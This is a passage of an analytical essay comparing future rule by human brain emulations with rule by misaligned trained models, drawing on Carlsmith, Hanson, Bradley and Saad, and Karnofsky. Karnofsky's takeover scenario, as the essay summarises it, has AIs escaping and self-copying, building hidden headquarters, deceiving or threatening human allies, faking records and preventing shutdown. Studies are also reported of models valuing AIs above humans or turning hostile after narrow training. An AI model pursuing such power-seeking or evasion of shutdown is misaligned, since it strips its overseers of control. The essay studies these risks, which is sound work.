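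He and his readers also disagreed with Hanson about how far emulations might drift. In a passage quoted in the discussion, Hanson argued that human culture can already express a very wide range of values, that emulations would inherit this flexibility, and that people who fear value drift shouldn't focus especially on AI. Garfinkel replied that human biology at least strongly biases people towards certain values, which an AI need not share. One reader thought even the emulations in *The Age of Em* were not very different from people who lived 150,000 years ago.

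This seems right for unedited emulations. They may work longer hours and care less about deletion, but they still have human fears, affections and ways of reasoning. This protection against catastrophe weakens as employers alter those features, and disappears if outsourcing to unconscious modules leaves no whole human minds. The move to farming made many lives worse, but it left people who could experience those lives and want something else, whereas an economy made up only of such modules would leave no one who could.

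Garfinkel thought new technology and economic conditions had changed societies more than random drift in values had. The change from foraging to farming didn't begin with people deciding they approved of inequality. If the same is true of emulation societies, choosing kind people to scan would help less than Shulman hoped, because kind people would face the same pressure to cut costs. Laws about copying, ownership and access to reward centres might matter more than anyone's initial character.

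Some value drift is also worth having. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, and people turned against it partly because children don't inherit their parents' opinions exactly. Shulman's loyal officials would never change their views this way. If the original saw nothing wrong with an order to enslave someone, a copy who began to doubt it would be erased the same day.

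## Why rule by misaligned models was judged a loss

An emulation starts with a human being's motives, which it may later lose through editing or competition, whereas a trained model may never have had them. People who fear rule by trained models usually begin with this difference. To show that such rule would be a disaster, they also need other premises, some of which apply just as well to emulations.

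### The case against misaligned rule

Those who judged rule by misaligned models a loss started from the fact that a trained model's motives don't come from copying a person. They argued that training can produce goals nobody intended, that a world run according to such goals would contain little that people value, and that living humans would lose power without agreeing to it.

Suppose a company trains a model to manage pension funds and rewards it whenever its reports satisfy the auditors. The model might come to care about the pensioners' savings or about satisfying the auditors. As long as the auditors catch every false report, both motives earn the same rewards, so the company can't use training to select one over the other. The difference would appear only when the model found a report it could safely falsify, and by then it might be managing most of the country's pensions.

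*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a longer version in six steps. The argument is that by 2070, people will be able to build systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks like science, persuasion and military strategy. There will be strong incentives to use them. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use. Some of these power-seeking systems will do enormous damage, for example a trillion dollars' worth. This will grow until nearly all humans have permanently lost power, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance of all this at about 5 per cent, raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022, and called his estimates subjective and unstable.

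A model with a mundane goal might still seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith compares this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup. A system trying to keep its power would plan around the people trying to remove it.

| Premise | Does it apply to emulations? |
|---|---|
| The rulers' motives don't come from a person | Not at first, though heavy editing could make it true |
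| The process that made them can produce goals nobody intended | An accurate scan should not, but editing and selection among copies can |
| A world run on those goals would contain little that people value | Only if emulations changed a great deal, or feel nothing |
| Living humans would lose power without agreeing to it | Yes, unless they chose the handover |

Humans would lose power to the new rulers regardless of how those rulers came to exist. Carlsmith says his caution about creating agents much more intelligent than us would apply similarly to new biological agents, including human ones. So anyone who thinks rule by trained models would be catastrophic simply because humans would no longer be in charge should think the same about rule by emulations. Those who welcome the emulations must be relying on the premises about motives and value.

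### Could the models build something good?

Carlsmith discusses whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe only in a short section near the end. He defines an existential catastrophe much as Ord does. He concedes that people who are optimistic about what misaligned systems would do with the world should think much less is at stake.

Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake to be optimistic about rule by misaligned models on the grounds that all sufficiently intelligent minds will discover the right goals and adopt them. A system programmed to lose at chess will get better at losing as it becomes more intelligent. It won't start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, even once it has learned what people mean by "good". He finds it harder to assess the idea that intelligent agents might converge on cooperation because it benefits them, though intelligent humans have committed plenty of atrocities.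 Whether cooperation benefits an agent depends on how much power the other side has, and he thinks it unwise to rely on this if the AIs are much stronger than we are.

He also mentions that the systems might be conscious, enjoy their existence, get what they want, or share some of our values, but he doesn't pursue these possibilities. That leaves a large gap in the argument, because the same features make a world of emulations look acceptable. If the models that took over were happy and cared about friendship and knowledge, the takeover could still be a terrible wrong to living people, but much of the future's value might survive.

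Carlsmith also objects to how power would change hands, whatever the models would build. He thinks that sharing power with AIs, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may eventually be right, and he denies that humans have a deep right to rule the systems they make. But he wants humanity to choose such a path deliberately and with understanding, and to keep control until it is mature enough to choose well. If humanity waits, it can still hand over power later, but a bad handover may be irreversible.

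The same reasoning counts against Hanson's emulation economy. Although each lawyer in his scenario agreed to be copied, nobody agreed to the world that those decisions together produced.

### Hanson says the future was never aligned

Hanson thinks people who worry about AI are mostly worried about change. In his 2023 Overcoming Bias post, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he makes this argument without assuming any AI. Human cultures have changed at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy, and Hanson expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. A decade would then bring as much cultural change as five centuries at today's rate. Our human descendants would soon have values very different from ours, and many of us might live long enough to come into conflict with them and be the weaker side.

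He compares this with the most dramatic AI scenario, in which one system suddenly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. The AI would come from metal and mathematics rather than sex and parenting, but he doubts that this matters much. The change would also be faster, though he finds such speed implausible. A single AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. Even in the gradual case, he says, it is far from certain that older minds could retire peacefully on their investments.

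A reader commented that Hanson's list of differences doesn't highlight the death of all humans. Hanson does mention it in an addition to the post, saying that people who fear AIs more must believe human descendants are much less likely to kill earlier generations, and asking how sure they are. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion Evidence* had already answered that generations often disagree about values but rarely have both the ability and the desire to exterminate their ancestors.

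Children eventually hold all the power, as Hanson had noted, so they could kill their parents. They almost never want to, probably because of something in human brains and upbringing. A faithful emulation would inherit whatever that is, at least at first, but we don't know whether a trained model would.

In his Quillette essay on "mind children", Hanson goes further and calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants". He defines your genes as whatever parts of you shape your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. He argues that, by this definition, most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. On his account, developers want AIs that fit into our society, so they give AIs tendencies to express and value things like laughter, love, art, law and liberty. Those AIs will help build later ones and pass on the same tendencies.

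He also imagines someone who wants to stop people leaving Earth because space is bigger and its inhabitants would eventually dominate. He thinks this is a mistake, since nobody lives in space yet and the future settlers would be our own descendants. He sees AIs as descendants too, who will spread through the space of possible minds. Natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, however strange, so he considers an instinct to fight them an evolutionary error.

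But natural selection also favours having as many children as you can support, and few people feel obliged to. In making the comparison with space, Hanson assumes what he needs to prove, because the settlers would have human brains. An AI easily counts as a descendant under his broad definition of genes, but the definition doesn't help much in predicting which parts of our culture the AI would keep. A misaligned model would have good reason to keep our engineering and mathematics, which are useful for nearly any purpose, but might have no reason to keep our jokes.

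### Is it prejudice to fear an AI?

Hanson also accuses worried people of "othering" AIs, treating them as alien and threatening because they are different. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023), he says they do this partly because they recoil from the idea of a metal mind and partly because they fear change and know little about what future AIs will be like.

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs and then answers Hanson's accusation that people fear future AIs more than future humans only out of loyalty to their own group. People with this extra fear think AIs are more likely to kill, steal and overthrow governments, and more likely to create a future with almost no value. Hanson thinks AIs are no worse than future humans in either respect. If he is right, these reasons don't justify the extra fear.

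Carlsmith agrees that mistaking difference for danger has a terrible history. But he points out that some differences are dangerous, and that keeping a murderer away from your children isn't bigotry. He adds that the people most worried about AI are generally happy to care about digital minds and don't mind that those minds run on silicon.

Hanson expects AIs to resemble us because developers will design them for roles in a human economy, where laws and social pressure will restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks this moves too quickly from fitting into an economy to having human-like values. It also assumes that laws protecting humans will still work once AIs have most of the hard power. I expect the pension company's model would fit into the economy very well, whichever set of motives it had.

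Carlsmith is more interested in the other half of Hanson's case, that future humans will be stranger than we expect. Suppose human values drifted until our descendants built a world we would find worthless even after careful reflection. If we care about the future, this seems to be a reason to control drift in human values as well, not to relax about AI.

Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values in advance. Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad to have their own values. Even beings who wanted to create as much suffering as possible would be glad that nobody had stopped them from existing. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad on reflection. If we could persuade Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson can't easily use this defence of change,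 because he thinks reasoning played little part in changing values.

Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling what later people will value, and thinks people working on AI should too. Choosing which of two possible people will exist doesn't brainwash either of them, but he notes that training an AI is less like making such a choice and raises a more serious worry about brainwashing.

A commenter says the essay overlooks another part of Hanson's view, that AIs needn't form a single side. Intelligent people could perhaps defeat everyone else in a fight, but they don't think of themselves as an army. AIs with different aims might have equally little reason to unite, and every AI invited to join a plot could expose it. Another commenter replies that this helps only if many of the AIs are reliably aligned. That seems right, since misaligned AIs could destroy humanity by fighting each other,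 even if they never united.

### What Grace wanted to keep

In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a recorded conversation between Hanson and Katja Grace, an AI researcher. By his account, Grace said it would be bad if most of the long-run future went to value systems that produced nothing she considered good. Hanson answered that people had already changed their values about family, work, religion and much else. Grace suspected that people had mostly changed what they wanted as a means to other things, and that a core, such as the enjoyment of experience, had stayed fairly constant.

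Hanson doubted that anyone can identify the core. We may want money so that people will like us, or want people to like us so that we can make money, and we often can't tell which. You might not mind losing a favourite song if people still enjoy hip hop, losing hip hop if they still enjoy music, or losing music if they still enjoy something difficult and expressive. He saw no principle for deciding where to stop.

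Grace imagined a world in which nothing happens except that a number in a ledger gets bigger. She was sure that such a world would lack what she cares about, even though she couldn't define it. This is a good answer to Hanson's puzzle, because people can recognize when something they value is completely absent without being able to say exactly what it is.

Grace also thought it mattered whether the AIs would experience anything. Hanson suggested that developers could cheaply add experience to every AI, because customers would want AIs that seemed to have feelings, and the easiest way to make them seem so might be to give them real ones. Grace doubted that conscious joy would be cheap to add, and thought people might prefer some of their machine servants to feel nothing. Hanson's argument is also hard to reconcile with language models, which already describe joy fluently, so a company that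 wants only the appearance of feeling can get it without knowing whether the model feels anything.

When Grace asked about delaying change to gain more influence over future values, Hanson said delay would probably make little difference in the long run. He also thought it unfair to our descendants, who should choose what they become. He said that if people in 1960 had decided what all later computers could be like, the result would probably have been bad. He feared more that humanity would block every strange future, never leave the solar system and slowly decay.

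The computers of 1960 are a poor comparison, though, because their designers could replace any machine they disliked, whereas Grace was worried about a change that nobody could undo.

In another conversation that Lantz paraphrased, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, told Hanson that most ancient people would get over the shock of our world and find much to like in it, and that he would mostly accept a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. Hanson replied with a list of things that would upset the ancients, including our neglect of their gods, our lack of respect for elders and our ideas about marriage. We can't ask the ancients, but these are disagreements between people who all think gods, elders and marriage are worth arguing about. The list doesn't show that we would recognise anything in the goals of a misaligned AI.

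### Being impartial about who inherits

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who is more optimistic about AI than most writers on its risks, objects on moral grounds. He thinks preferring human values to AI values is arbitrary from an impartial point of view. Unlike an asteroid that killed everyone, an AI takeover would leave other beings in our place. Barnett expects these beings to be conscious and, because they learn from human data, to share many of our social and moral concepts. He respects the freedom of people whose values he dislikes, and would give AIs the same respect. If large numbers of happy beings are good, a huge AI population might be better than a small human one.

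The best answer is that a being can have interests that matter without wanting good things. If a conscious AI wanted only to calculate more digits of pi, we might have strong reasons not to hurt it. But if it controlled the galaxy, it would fill the galaxy with calculators and create other minds only where they helped with the calculation. Someone who cared equally about the happiness of every being, human or not, would still regret this, because a galaxy that could have held vast numbers of happy lives would hold very few. We can refuse to favour humans merely because they are human and still care what the rulers would do.

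Barnett could reply that humans aren't impartial benefactors either. We run factory farms, and he doubts that moral arguments have much influence on how economies develop. So we can't settle the comparison by definition. We would need to know what goals a particular model had and what humans would otherwise have done.

Some impartial theories count the satisfaction of any preference as good. On such a theory, the AI's success with pi has some value, but the preferences of eight billion people who don't want to lose their world count too. Uncertainty about which theory is right is another reason to avoid a permanent handover, although Barnett points out that if we delay, people will die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

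### What trained models choose

Hanson expects models to absorb our values and Carlsmith doubts it, so it would help to know what existing models prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models (18 open-source and 5 proprietary). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which event it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the options so that a habit of choosing "A" wouldn't look like a preference.

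They then tried to explain each model's choices by giving every outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², to allow for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal, bell-shaped distribution. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The better these predictions fit the actual choices, the more the model behaves as if it had a single ranking of outcomes.

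Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles in the models' preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. A model that chose by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of groups of three. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, and a utility function described their choices better. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have values in a meaningful sense, and reported that some valued AIs above humans despite the developers' efforts to control what the models say.

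The results are good evidence that the answers aren't random scraps of training data. They are weaker evidence about what a model would do with power, because it could answer consistently without having the motives its answers suggest, just as a novelist could answer all 500 questions consistently as her villain. Consistency also doesn't show whether the values are human or alien, since either could be orderly. The preference for AIs over humans is more troubling for Hanson, because developers were presumably not trying to teach it. But when the researchers retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, and the change carried over to new situations. So unwanted preferences may be correctable once someone finds them.

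Corrections can also go wrong. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, note how hard it is to change a language model's behaviour in only one narrow area, and cite 2025 work by Betley and colleagues. Betley's group trained models to write code with hidden security flaws. Some of the models then sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The experiment is a small example of training producing tendencies beyond those it rewarded. But the researchers deliberately trained the models to do something bad, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has such effects.

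Human writing gives a model our languages, our facts and a detailed knowledge of what people care about. It includes moral arguments and love letters, but also propaganda and the speeches of fictional murderers. It doesn't give the model a body, a childhood, or the parts of a brain that make company pleasant and another person's pain upsetting. A model could therefore know what people care about without caring about it, just as someone born without a sense of taste could learn from cookery books, and might even write a good one, without ever enjoying food.

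In his conversation with Grace, Hanson argued that this needn't matter. He said we pressure children to act as though they share our values until they do, and companies will put the same pressure on AIs because customers want it. He may be right, but children begin with brains that respond to affection and disapproval in particular ways, and we don't know how much of their moral education depends on this. An emulation would start with such a brain, whereas a model has only what training happened to build in its place.

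### Would you do this to Emma?

Developers test trained models in staged situations, change whatever they dislike and test again. This seems prudent if models may have dangerous goals. Bradley and Saad ask us to imagine someone doing the same to a mind modelled on human brains.

In the story, a company called OpenMind builds Emma in 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers. She starts as a rough average of many brains and can barely think. After several million years' worth of computation, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and after about another million it becomes coherent. She therefore has a human kind of brain without being a copy of any particular person. But a long process of trial and error has shaped her motives, much as training shapes a model's.

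OpenMind tricks her into thinking she has escaped, and gives her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It makes her anxious or afraid whenever she has a forbidden thought, until she stops having such thoughts. For office work, it starts her in a state in which she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. She lives through about ten million subjective years of this in less than two calendar years. Her copies then go through another ten billion years of tests before OpenMind starts selling her, with special editions for armies and totalitarian governments.

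Bradley and Saad count ten ways OpenMind plausibly wrongs her. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her and brainwashes her. It also watches her constantly, exploits her work, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any say in how others treat her.

OpenMind can't justify its treatment of Emma by saying that her life is good overall. As the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out, having once helped a colleague get a pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. And a happy Emma at the end can't compensate the versions that OpenMind deleted. Nor can OpenMind justify it by saying that a less scrupulous rival would treat her worse, because every company could make that excuse, and together they would create the race they all claim to fear.

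Carlsmith thinks alignment could make our treatment of AIs more acceptable, because asking a willing mind to help us is different from forcing an unwilling one. But Bradley and Saad argue that making Emma want this life wouldn't justify how OpenMind got her to want it. They compare her with an imaginary conscious spacecraft designed to love the idea of diving into the Sun. Even if building the spacecraft were permissible, Emma's case would be different, because OpenMind couldn't create her with the right desires from the beginning. It would have to deceive and brainwash her into having them, and her eventual consent couldn't justify that.

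Most people who are horrified by this would probably accept similar tests on a language model. OpenMind also worries that Emma's motives are dangerous, so that worry alone can't explain the difference. Dangerous motives can justify some restrictions on anyone. We lock up violent people, but we require evidence of what they did, and we don't torture them until they think differently.

Moral status explains more of the difference. Bradley and Saad describe a second system, Antony, trained from data in 2030, who senses the world, acts in it and has several features that leading theories associate with consciousness. They say that if Antony has interests like ours, most of the objections to Emma's treatment also apply to his. On current evidence, they would give Emma at least a 50 per cent chance of being conscious and having interests that matter. They think it would be unreasonable to give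 less than a 1 per cent chance that her interests are comparable to a human's, and that even a 1 per cent chance would be a high risk to impose on so many copies for so long. They claim only a modest probability for Antony, but still enough that his treatment would require a justification.

Familiarity also influences our reaction. If OpenMind had called Emma "System 14" and described her remembered holiday as a "starting configuration", many readers would mind less, although nothing would have changed for her. That part of the reaction is a bias. Her resemblance to us still matters, because a brain that works like ours is better evidence of consciousness than a name or a friendly manner. Bradley and Saad add that we may judge emulations more fairly than trained models, because nobody is making money from emulations yet.

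They suggest delaying both kinds of system until we know how to make them safe without mistreating them, or at least taxing the use of AIs that show signs of having interests. They also point out that it's hard to choose which kind to build. We might make an unfamiliar mind suffer in ways we can't imagine. A mind more like ours would be easier to understand, but we could be more confident that testing it in these ways was wrong. The main reason to trust an emulation with power is that its motives are human, but the more human it is, the harder it is to justify testing whether it deserves that trust.

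## How the judgement decided which outcomes counted as disasters

Bradley and Saad kept the tests the same and changed the mind being tested. Karnofsky's writing allows a similar comparison about power. In 2021 he described a world that digital people dominate, and in 2022 one in which trained models of roughly human ability defeat humanity. In both, the digital minds prevail because they are easy to copy and hardware is plentiful. He thought the first world could turn out very good or very bad, but presented the second as a threat to civilisation. Since one person wrote both about a year apart, temperament and politics explain less of this contrast than they would of one between, say, Hanson and Carlsmith.

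### A world that digital people dominate

Karnofsky writes mainly about emulations in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021). He also includes beings unlike us in many ways, provided we can properly think of them as "descendants" of humanity, but he doesn't explain what would make a being a descendant. He comes closer to a definition in the companion FAQ on Cold Takes, saying that most of his points would apply to any digital being that has moral value and rights and is at least as skilled as a person.

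He therefore uses "digital person" to mean something with moral status, whatever its goals. A conscious trained model that deserved rights and hated humans would meet both conditions in the FAQ, and only the word "descendants" could exclude it.

Karnofsky says *The Age of Em* inspired much of the post, although he finds the book too specific and doesn't expect a real world of digital people to resemble it much. His digital people might run thousands or millions of times faster than we do. Like the members of Shulman's superorganisms, they could try different approaches on many copies and keep the most successful one. Karnofsky lists this as a productivity gain, and suggests that temporary copies could retire to a pleasant virtual life, running slowly to save money.

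He predicts that digital people will be the dominant political and military players. But if they stay on good terms with biological humans, he expects biological humans to have technology far beyond today's, including medicine that could cure ageing. He doesn't discuss what would happen if the two groups fell out.

Most of the dangers Karnofsky describes fall on digital people. If the owners of servers could run whatever they liked, they could force copies to work or experiment on them. An authoritarian government could keep itself in power with the resets that make digital societies so stable, perhaps on a server light-years away from anyone who wanted to intervene. The same resets could permanently protect basic rights. Karnofsky concludes that the early years could irreversibly decide which kind of world results.

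### A population that attacks

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He puts off the question of why they would want to, and asks readers to suppose that, for some weird reason, people keep designing AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. He then considers whether the AIs would win.

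Earlier writers usually gave such an AI abilities far beyond any human's, such as inventing new weapons or manipulating anyone it spoke to. Karnofsky thinks human ability would be enough. A company would run huge numbers of copies. Their work would pay for more copies, and they would look for ways to run more of them on the same hardware. Meanwhile they would mostly behave themselves, just as people planning a revolution avoid attacks that are bound to fail.

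Humans could switch off their servers, so they would need property of their own, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might recruit human allies with threats, lies or genuine promises of good treatment later, and have those allies rent servers and buy land in their own names. Or they might fake a company's records so that its machines appeared to be doing the company's work. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today.

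Restricting the number of AIs might not help, because one that escaped could copy itself onto other computers, hire a few people and grow from there. Karnofsky describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks," an image he borrows from Shulman.

He also answers some objections. Many companies and governments having AIs would produce a balance of power only if the AIs took different sides. Warning signs might not help much, because people in civil wars start fighting quite suddenly when they see a chance to win together.

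One objection is that it might be fine, or even good, if AIs defeated us, since they may have rights too. Karnofsky agrees that they may, and says he would like a compromise that respected those rights. But AIs that could defeat us completely would not need to compromise. He would expect them to run the world on whatever goals they happened to have, possibly with no place for beauty and no effort to prevent suffering.

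### Three hundred million years of work

Karnofsky supports his claim about numbers with a calculation based on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020, which forecast when AI might match people by estimating how much computing it would need. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetical operation. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of

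10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds.

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so this is roughly 317 million years, which Karnofsky rounded to 300 million. The company could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, which is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He regarded it as only a starting point.

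The number of copies that could run at once depends on both the total and how long the training took. If the computers needed a year to perform 10³⁰ operations, they could run about 317 million copies at once. If they needed only a hundred days, there must be more computers, and they could run nearly 1.2 billion. The copies also don't sleep. A full-time human job takes about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so 317 million copies running continuously for a year would work as many hours as about 1.4 billion full-time human workers.

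All this assumes that training takes far more computing than running a copy, and that a single system can do almost any intellectual task that a person working remotely can do. Karnofsky chose figures to suit an early arrival, around 2036. He assumed that running a copy would take a tenth of the computing in the report's central estimate, and that training would take about ten times the report's central estimate of the computing available by then. He said that the central assumptions, with a later date, would give an even larger population. But if only the computing needed to run a copy rose to the central estimate of 10¹⁵, the total would fall to about 32 million years.

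The distinction between training and running a model has held up. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, training is still a fixed cost, after which developers can run any number of copies of the finished model. The size of the gap between the two is less certain, because since 2024 developers have improved results by letting models compute for longer before they answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that if a company needs a hundred times more computing on each task to reach a given ability, its hardware can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks at once. Karnofsky's 317 million copies would become about 3 million. Ord adds that the first human-level systems might even cost more than human workers, which would slow the cycle in which copies pay for more copies. His argument applies to extra computing while a model is in use, and the effects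 of extra computing during training are less predictable.

The price of a given level of AI performance has also fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, Luke Emberson and David Roodman found, according to the September 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. At that rate, falling prices would offset a hundredfold increase in running costs in about twenty-two months. However, they measured performance on mathematics, science and games of skill, and the price of having AI do a whole human job might fall more slowly.

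Cotra's forecast was too slow. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that effective computing power, which counts both extra hardware and better methods, grew 10.7-fold a year, whereas her model implied 3.6-fold. Her model erred mostly by underestimating improvements in methods. If better methods bring human-level AI earlier, the first system may need much less than 10³⁰ FLOP to train, and the company that trains it will own fewer computers. Better methods may also reduce the computing power each copy needs to run, so the ratio could move either way.

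Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) made a similar estimate for a real company in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* They compared the amount of text GPT-5 produced in a day with how much a person thinks in a working day, and with how much text GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take people a known time. Their central estimate, made for Epoch AI, was 7 million digital workers, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million, and it covered only tasks the model could already do. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by the brain's gives only about 100,000 workers if the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or a little over a million at Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴. Estimates for the same company in the same year therefore differ by a factor of about 70 depending on the method, so Karnofsky's 300 million is better read as an illustration than as a head count.

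### Giving the same computers to emulations

Suppose the company in the 2022 post instead ran 300 million emulations, copied from a few hundred people and working at the same speed as the trained models. We would have to assume the company had enough computers, because training a model leaves a company with an enormous amount of hardware and scanning a brain might not. Running the emulations could take about as much computing power as running the models. In a footnote to the 2021 FAQ, Karnofsky used 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for a computer that might be within a factor of ten of the power needed to simulate a brain.

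The emulations could earn money and rent more machines, just as the models could. In the FAQ, many of them work on building more computers and making digital people cheaper to run. Karnofsky writes that digital people would almost certainly want to stop biological humans from shutting off their server or otherwise interfering with it. In 2021 he treats this as an ordinary interest of people with legal rights, but in 2022 he treats the same precaution by trained models as a stage in a conquest.

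Emulations might find the next steps easier than the models would. They could ask brothers, sisters and old friends for help, and a court that recognised them as people would let them own land openly, so they wouldn't need a human buyer to hide a headquarters. Recognising emulations as our own could therefore bring them to power sooner.

To explain the danger from AI, Karnofsky himself asks us to imagine a huge and growing number of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He says we would be right to worry about them, so we should also worry about AIs without bodies. The human attackers have human brains and presumably had human childhoods, but neither fact makes them less dangerous.

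The emulations might find it harder to cooperate, though. Some of the 300 million would probably refuse to join an attack on their own families, and a few would warn them. Trained models might have no such loyalties. This difference affects how likely a joint attack is and how many would take part, but if equal numbers took part with the same skills and hardware, the source of their motives wouldn't affect who won.

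Whether the winners are people or machines does affect what happens afterwards. If the people from the other planet in Karnofsky's analogy won, they might kill or enslave us, which would be as terrible for us as the same treatment from machines. But they would presumably go on to raise children, play music and argue about justice. Karnofsky's reply to the objection that defeat might be fine doesn't apply to them, because it relies on AIs having goals unrelated to anything humans value. His analogy therefore supports the claim that we could lose, but not the claim that the winners would make a worthless world.

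Trained models might also never attack. If they were conscious, lived well and remained friendly to us, their world would be hard to distinguish from the better version of the one in the 2021 post. They might still end up in charge, through contracts and appointments that people agreed to one at a time. Karnofsky doesn't judge that case in either post.

### Five texts on dominant digital minds

The table shows that the earlier writers on emulations disagreed about what would be a disaster. It includes dangers that each writer treated as serious, even if he didn't call them disasters.

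| Text | Which minds | What they dominate | Disaster or serious danger | Not a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 1994 | Uploads of willing people | Population and paid work | Enslaved copies; violence, especially if humans keep uploads apart | Falling wages; most people's lineages shrinking |
| Bostrom, 2004 | Uploads, then the modules that replace them | The economy and its resources | The end of every kind of being we care about | Conscious machines replacing biological humans |
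| Shulman, 2010 | Groups of copies that accept deletion | The economy, police and armies | War or permanent tyranny under groups with bad values | Benevolent groups keeping order |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Digital people, including other "descendants" | Population, politics and armed force | Abuse of digital people; a permanent bad regime | Digital people deciding how biological humans live, on good terms |
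| Karnofsky, 2022 | Trained models of human ability | Population and resources, then armed force | Humans killed, enslaved or contained; a world run on alien goals | A compromise that respects AIs' rights |

Bostrom and Shulman described emulations bringing about some of the worst outcomes in the table. They judged emulations by what those minds might become and do, and did not excuse them simply because they came from human brains.

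Hanson, Bostrom and, in 2021, Karnofsky all accepted some futures in which biological humans no longer run the world. In 2022 Karnofsky described a violent loss of control, so he didn't directly contradict that position. None of the five texts contains a verdict on a peaceful handover to trained models, so we can't tell whether he would have objected to the models themselves or only to the violence. Hanson later accepted something close to such a handover when he called AIs our "mind children".

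### Why the two posts might differ

Karnofsky may have judged the two populations differently because he saw one as humanity's descendants and the other as strangers. But the posts also differ in other ways, some of which explain the contrast at least as well.

The most obvious explanation, which accounts for most of the difference in tone, is that he assumed good terms in 2021 and a coordinated attack by the trained models in 2022. The second post therefore describes a disaster. He said he was leaving the reasons for such an attack to later posts. Had he imagined 300 million emulations attacking, he would surely have called that a disaster too.

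It doesn't explain why he placed the burden of proof differently for AI and digital people. In 2022 he argued that anyone who believes AI could defeat humanity should already be worried, even before considering whether it would form goals of its own. He wrote that if we are going to build something that could end civilisation if it tried, we should presume it is dangerous and ask, "Why wouldn't it be?" He had written that digital people would become the dominant military players, but he didn't ask readers to presume they were dangerous until someone showed otherwise.

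Karnofsky also wrote in 2022 that very few things could have human abilities and still outnumber and out-resource us. He named AI as one candidate and, in a footnote, dismissed alien invaders as unlikely. He didn't mention digital people, although the year before he had described them outnumbering and out-resourcing us. The omission is suggestive, but the post was about AI and didn't need to list every other danger. He may also have left digital people out because he expected them to arrive soon only if advanced AI first sped up the research, which made AI the earlier problem.

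Another possibility is that writers disagree about whether emulations would use violence or take human property. Hanson thought that shared laws and markets would give emulations reasons to leave human property alone. In 2022, Karnofsky thought a large enough population of emulations could get around the law and then overpower whoever enforced it. Two people with identical values could reach opposite verdicts if their forecasts differed in this way. Caplan cared more than Hanson did about the survival of biological humans, but was less worried in practice because he expected digital workers to be docile.

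Hanson's exchange with Caplan is also the clearest case where a disagreement about facts can't fully explain the difference in judgement. Caplan's question took the extinction of biological humans as given, and the two men still disagreed about how bad it was. They also disagreed about whether emulations would be conscious, so some factual doubt remained. But how much they valued emulations could clearly change their verdict on human extinction.

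That doesn't prove the same thing about Karnofsky. He may have believed that emulations would be gentler than trained models, but he didn't argue for it in 2021. He made good relations between emulations and humans a condition of his forecast.

The posts also had different purposes. In 2021 Karnofsky wanted readers to see how strange and fast the future could be, and he gave only a short section to whether it would be good. That he didn't describe a war between humans and digital people is therefore only weak evidence that he thought such a war impossible or acceptable. In 2022 he wanted people who found war with AI comical to take it seriously, and describing one for that purpose doesn't imply that he thought it the usual outcome.

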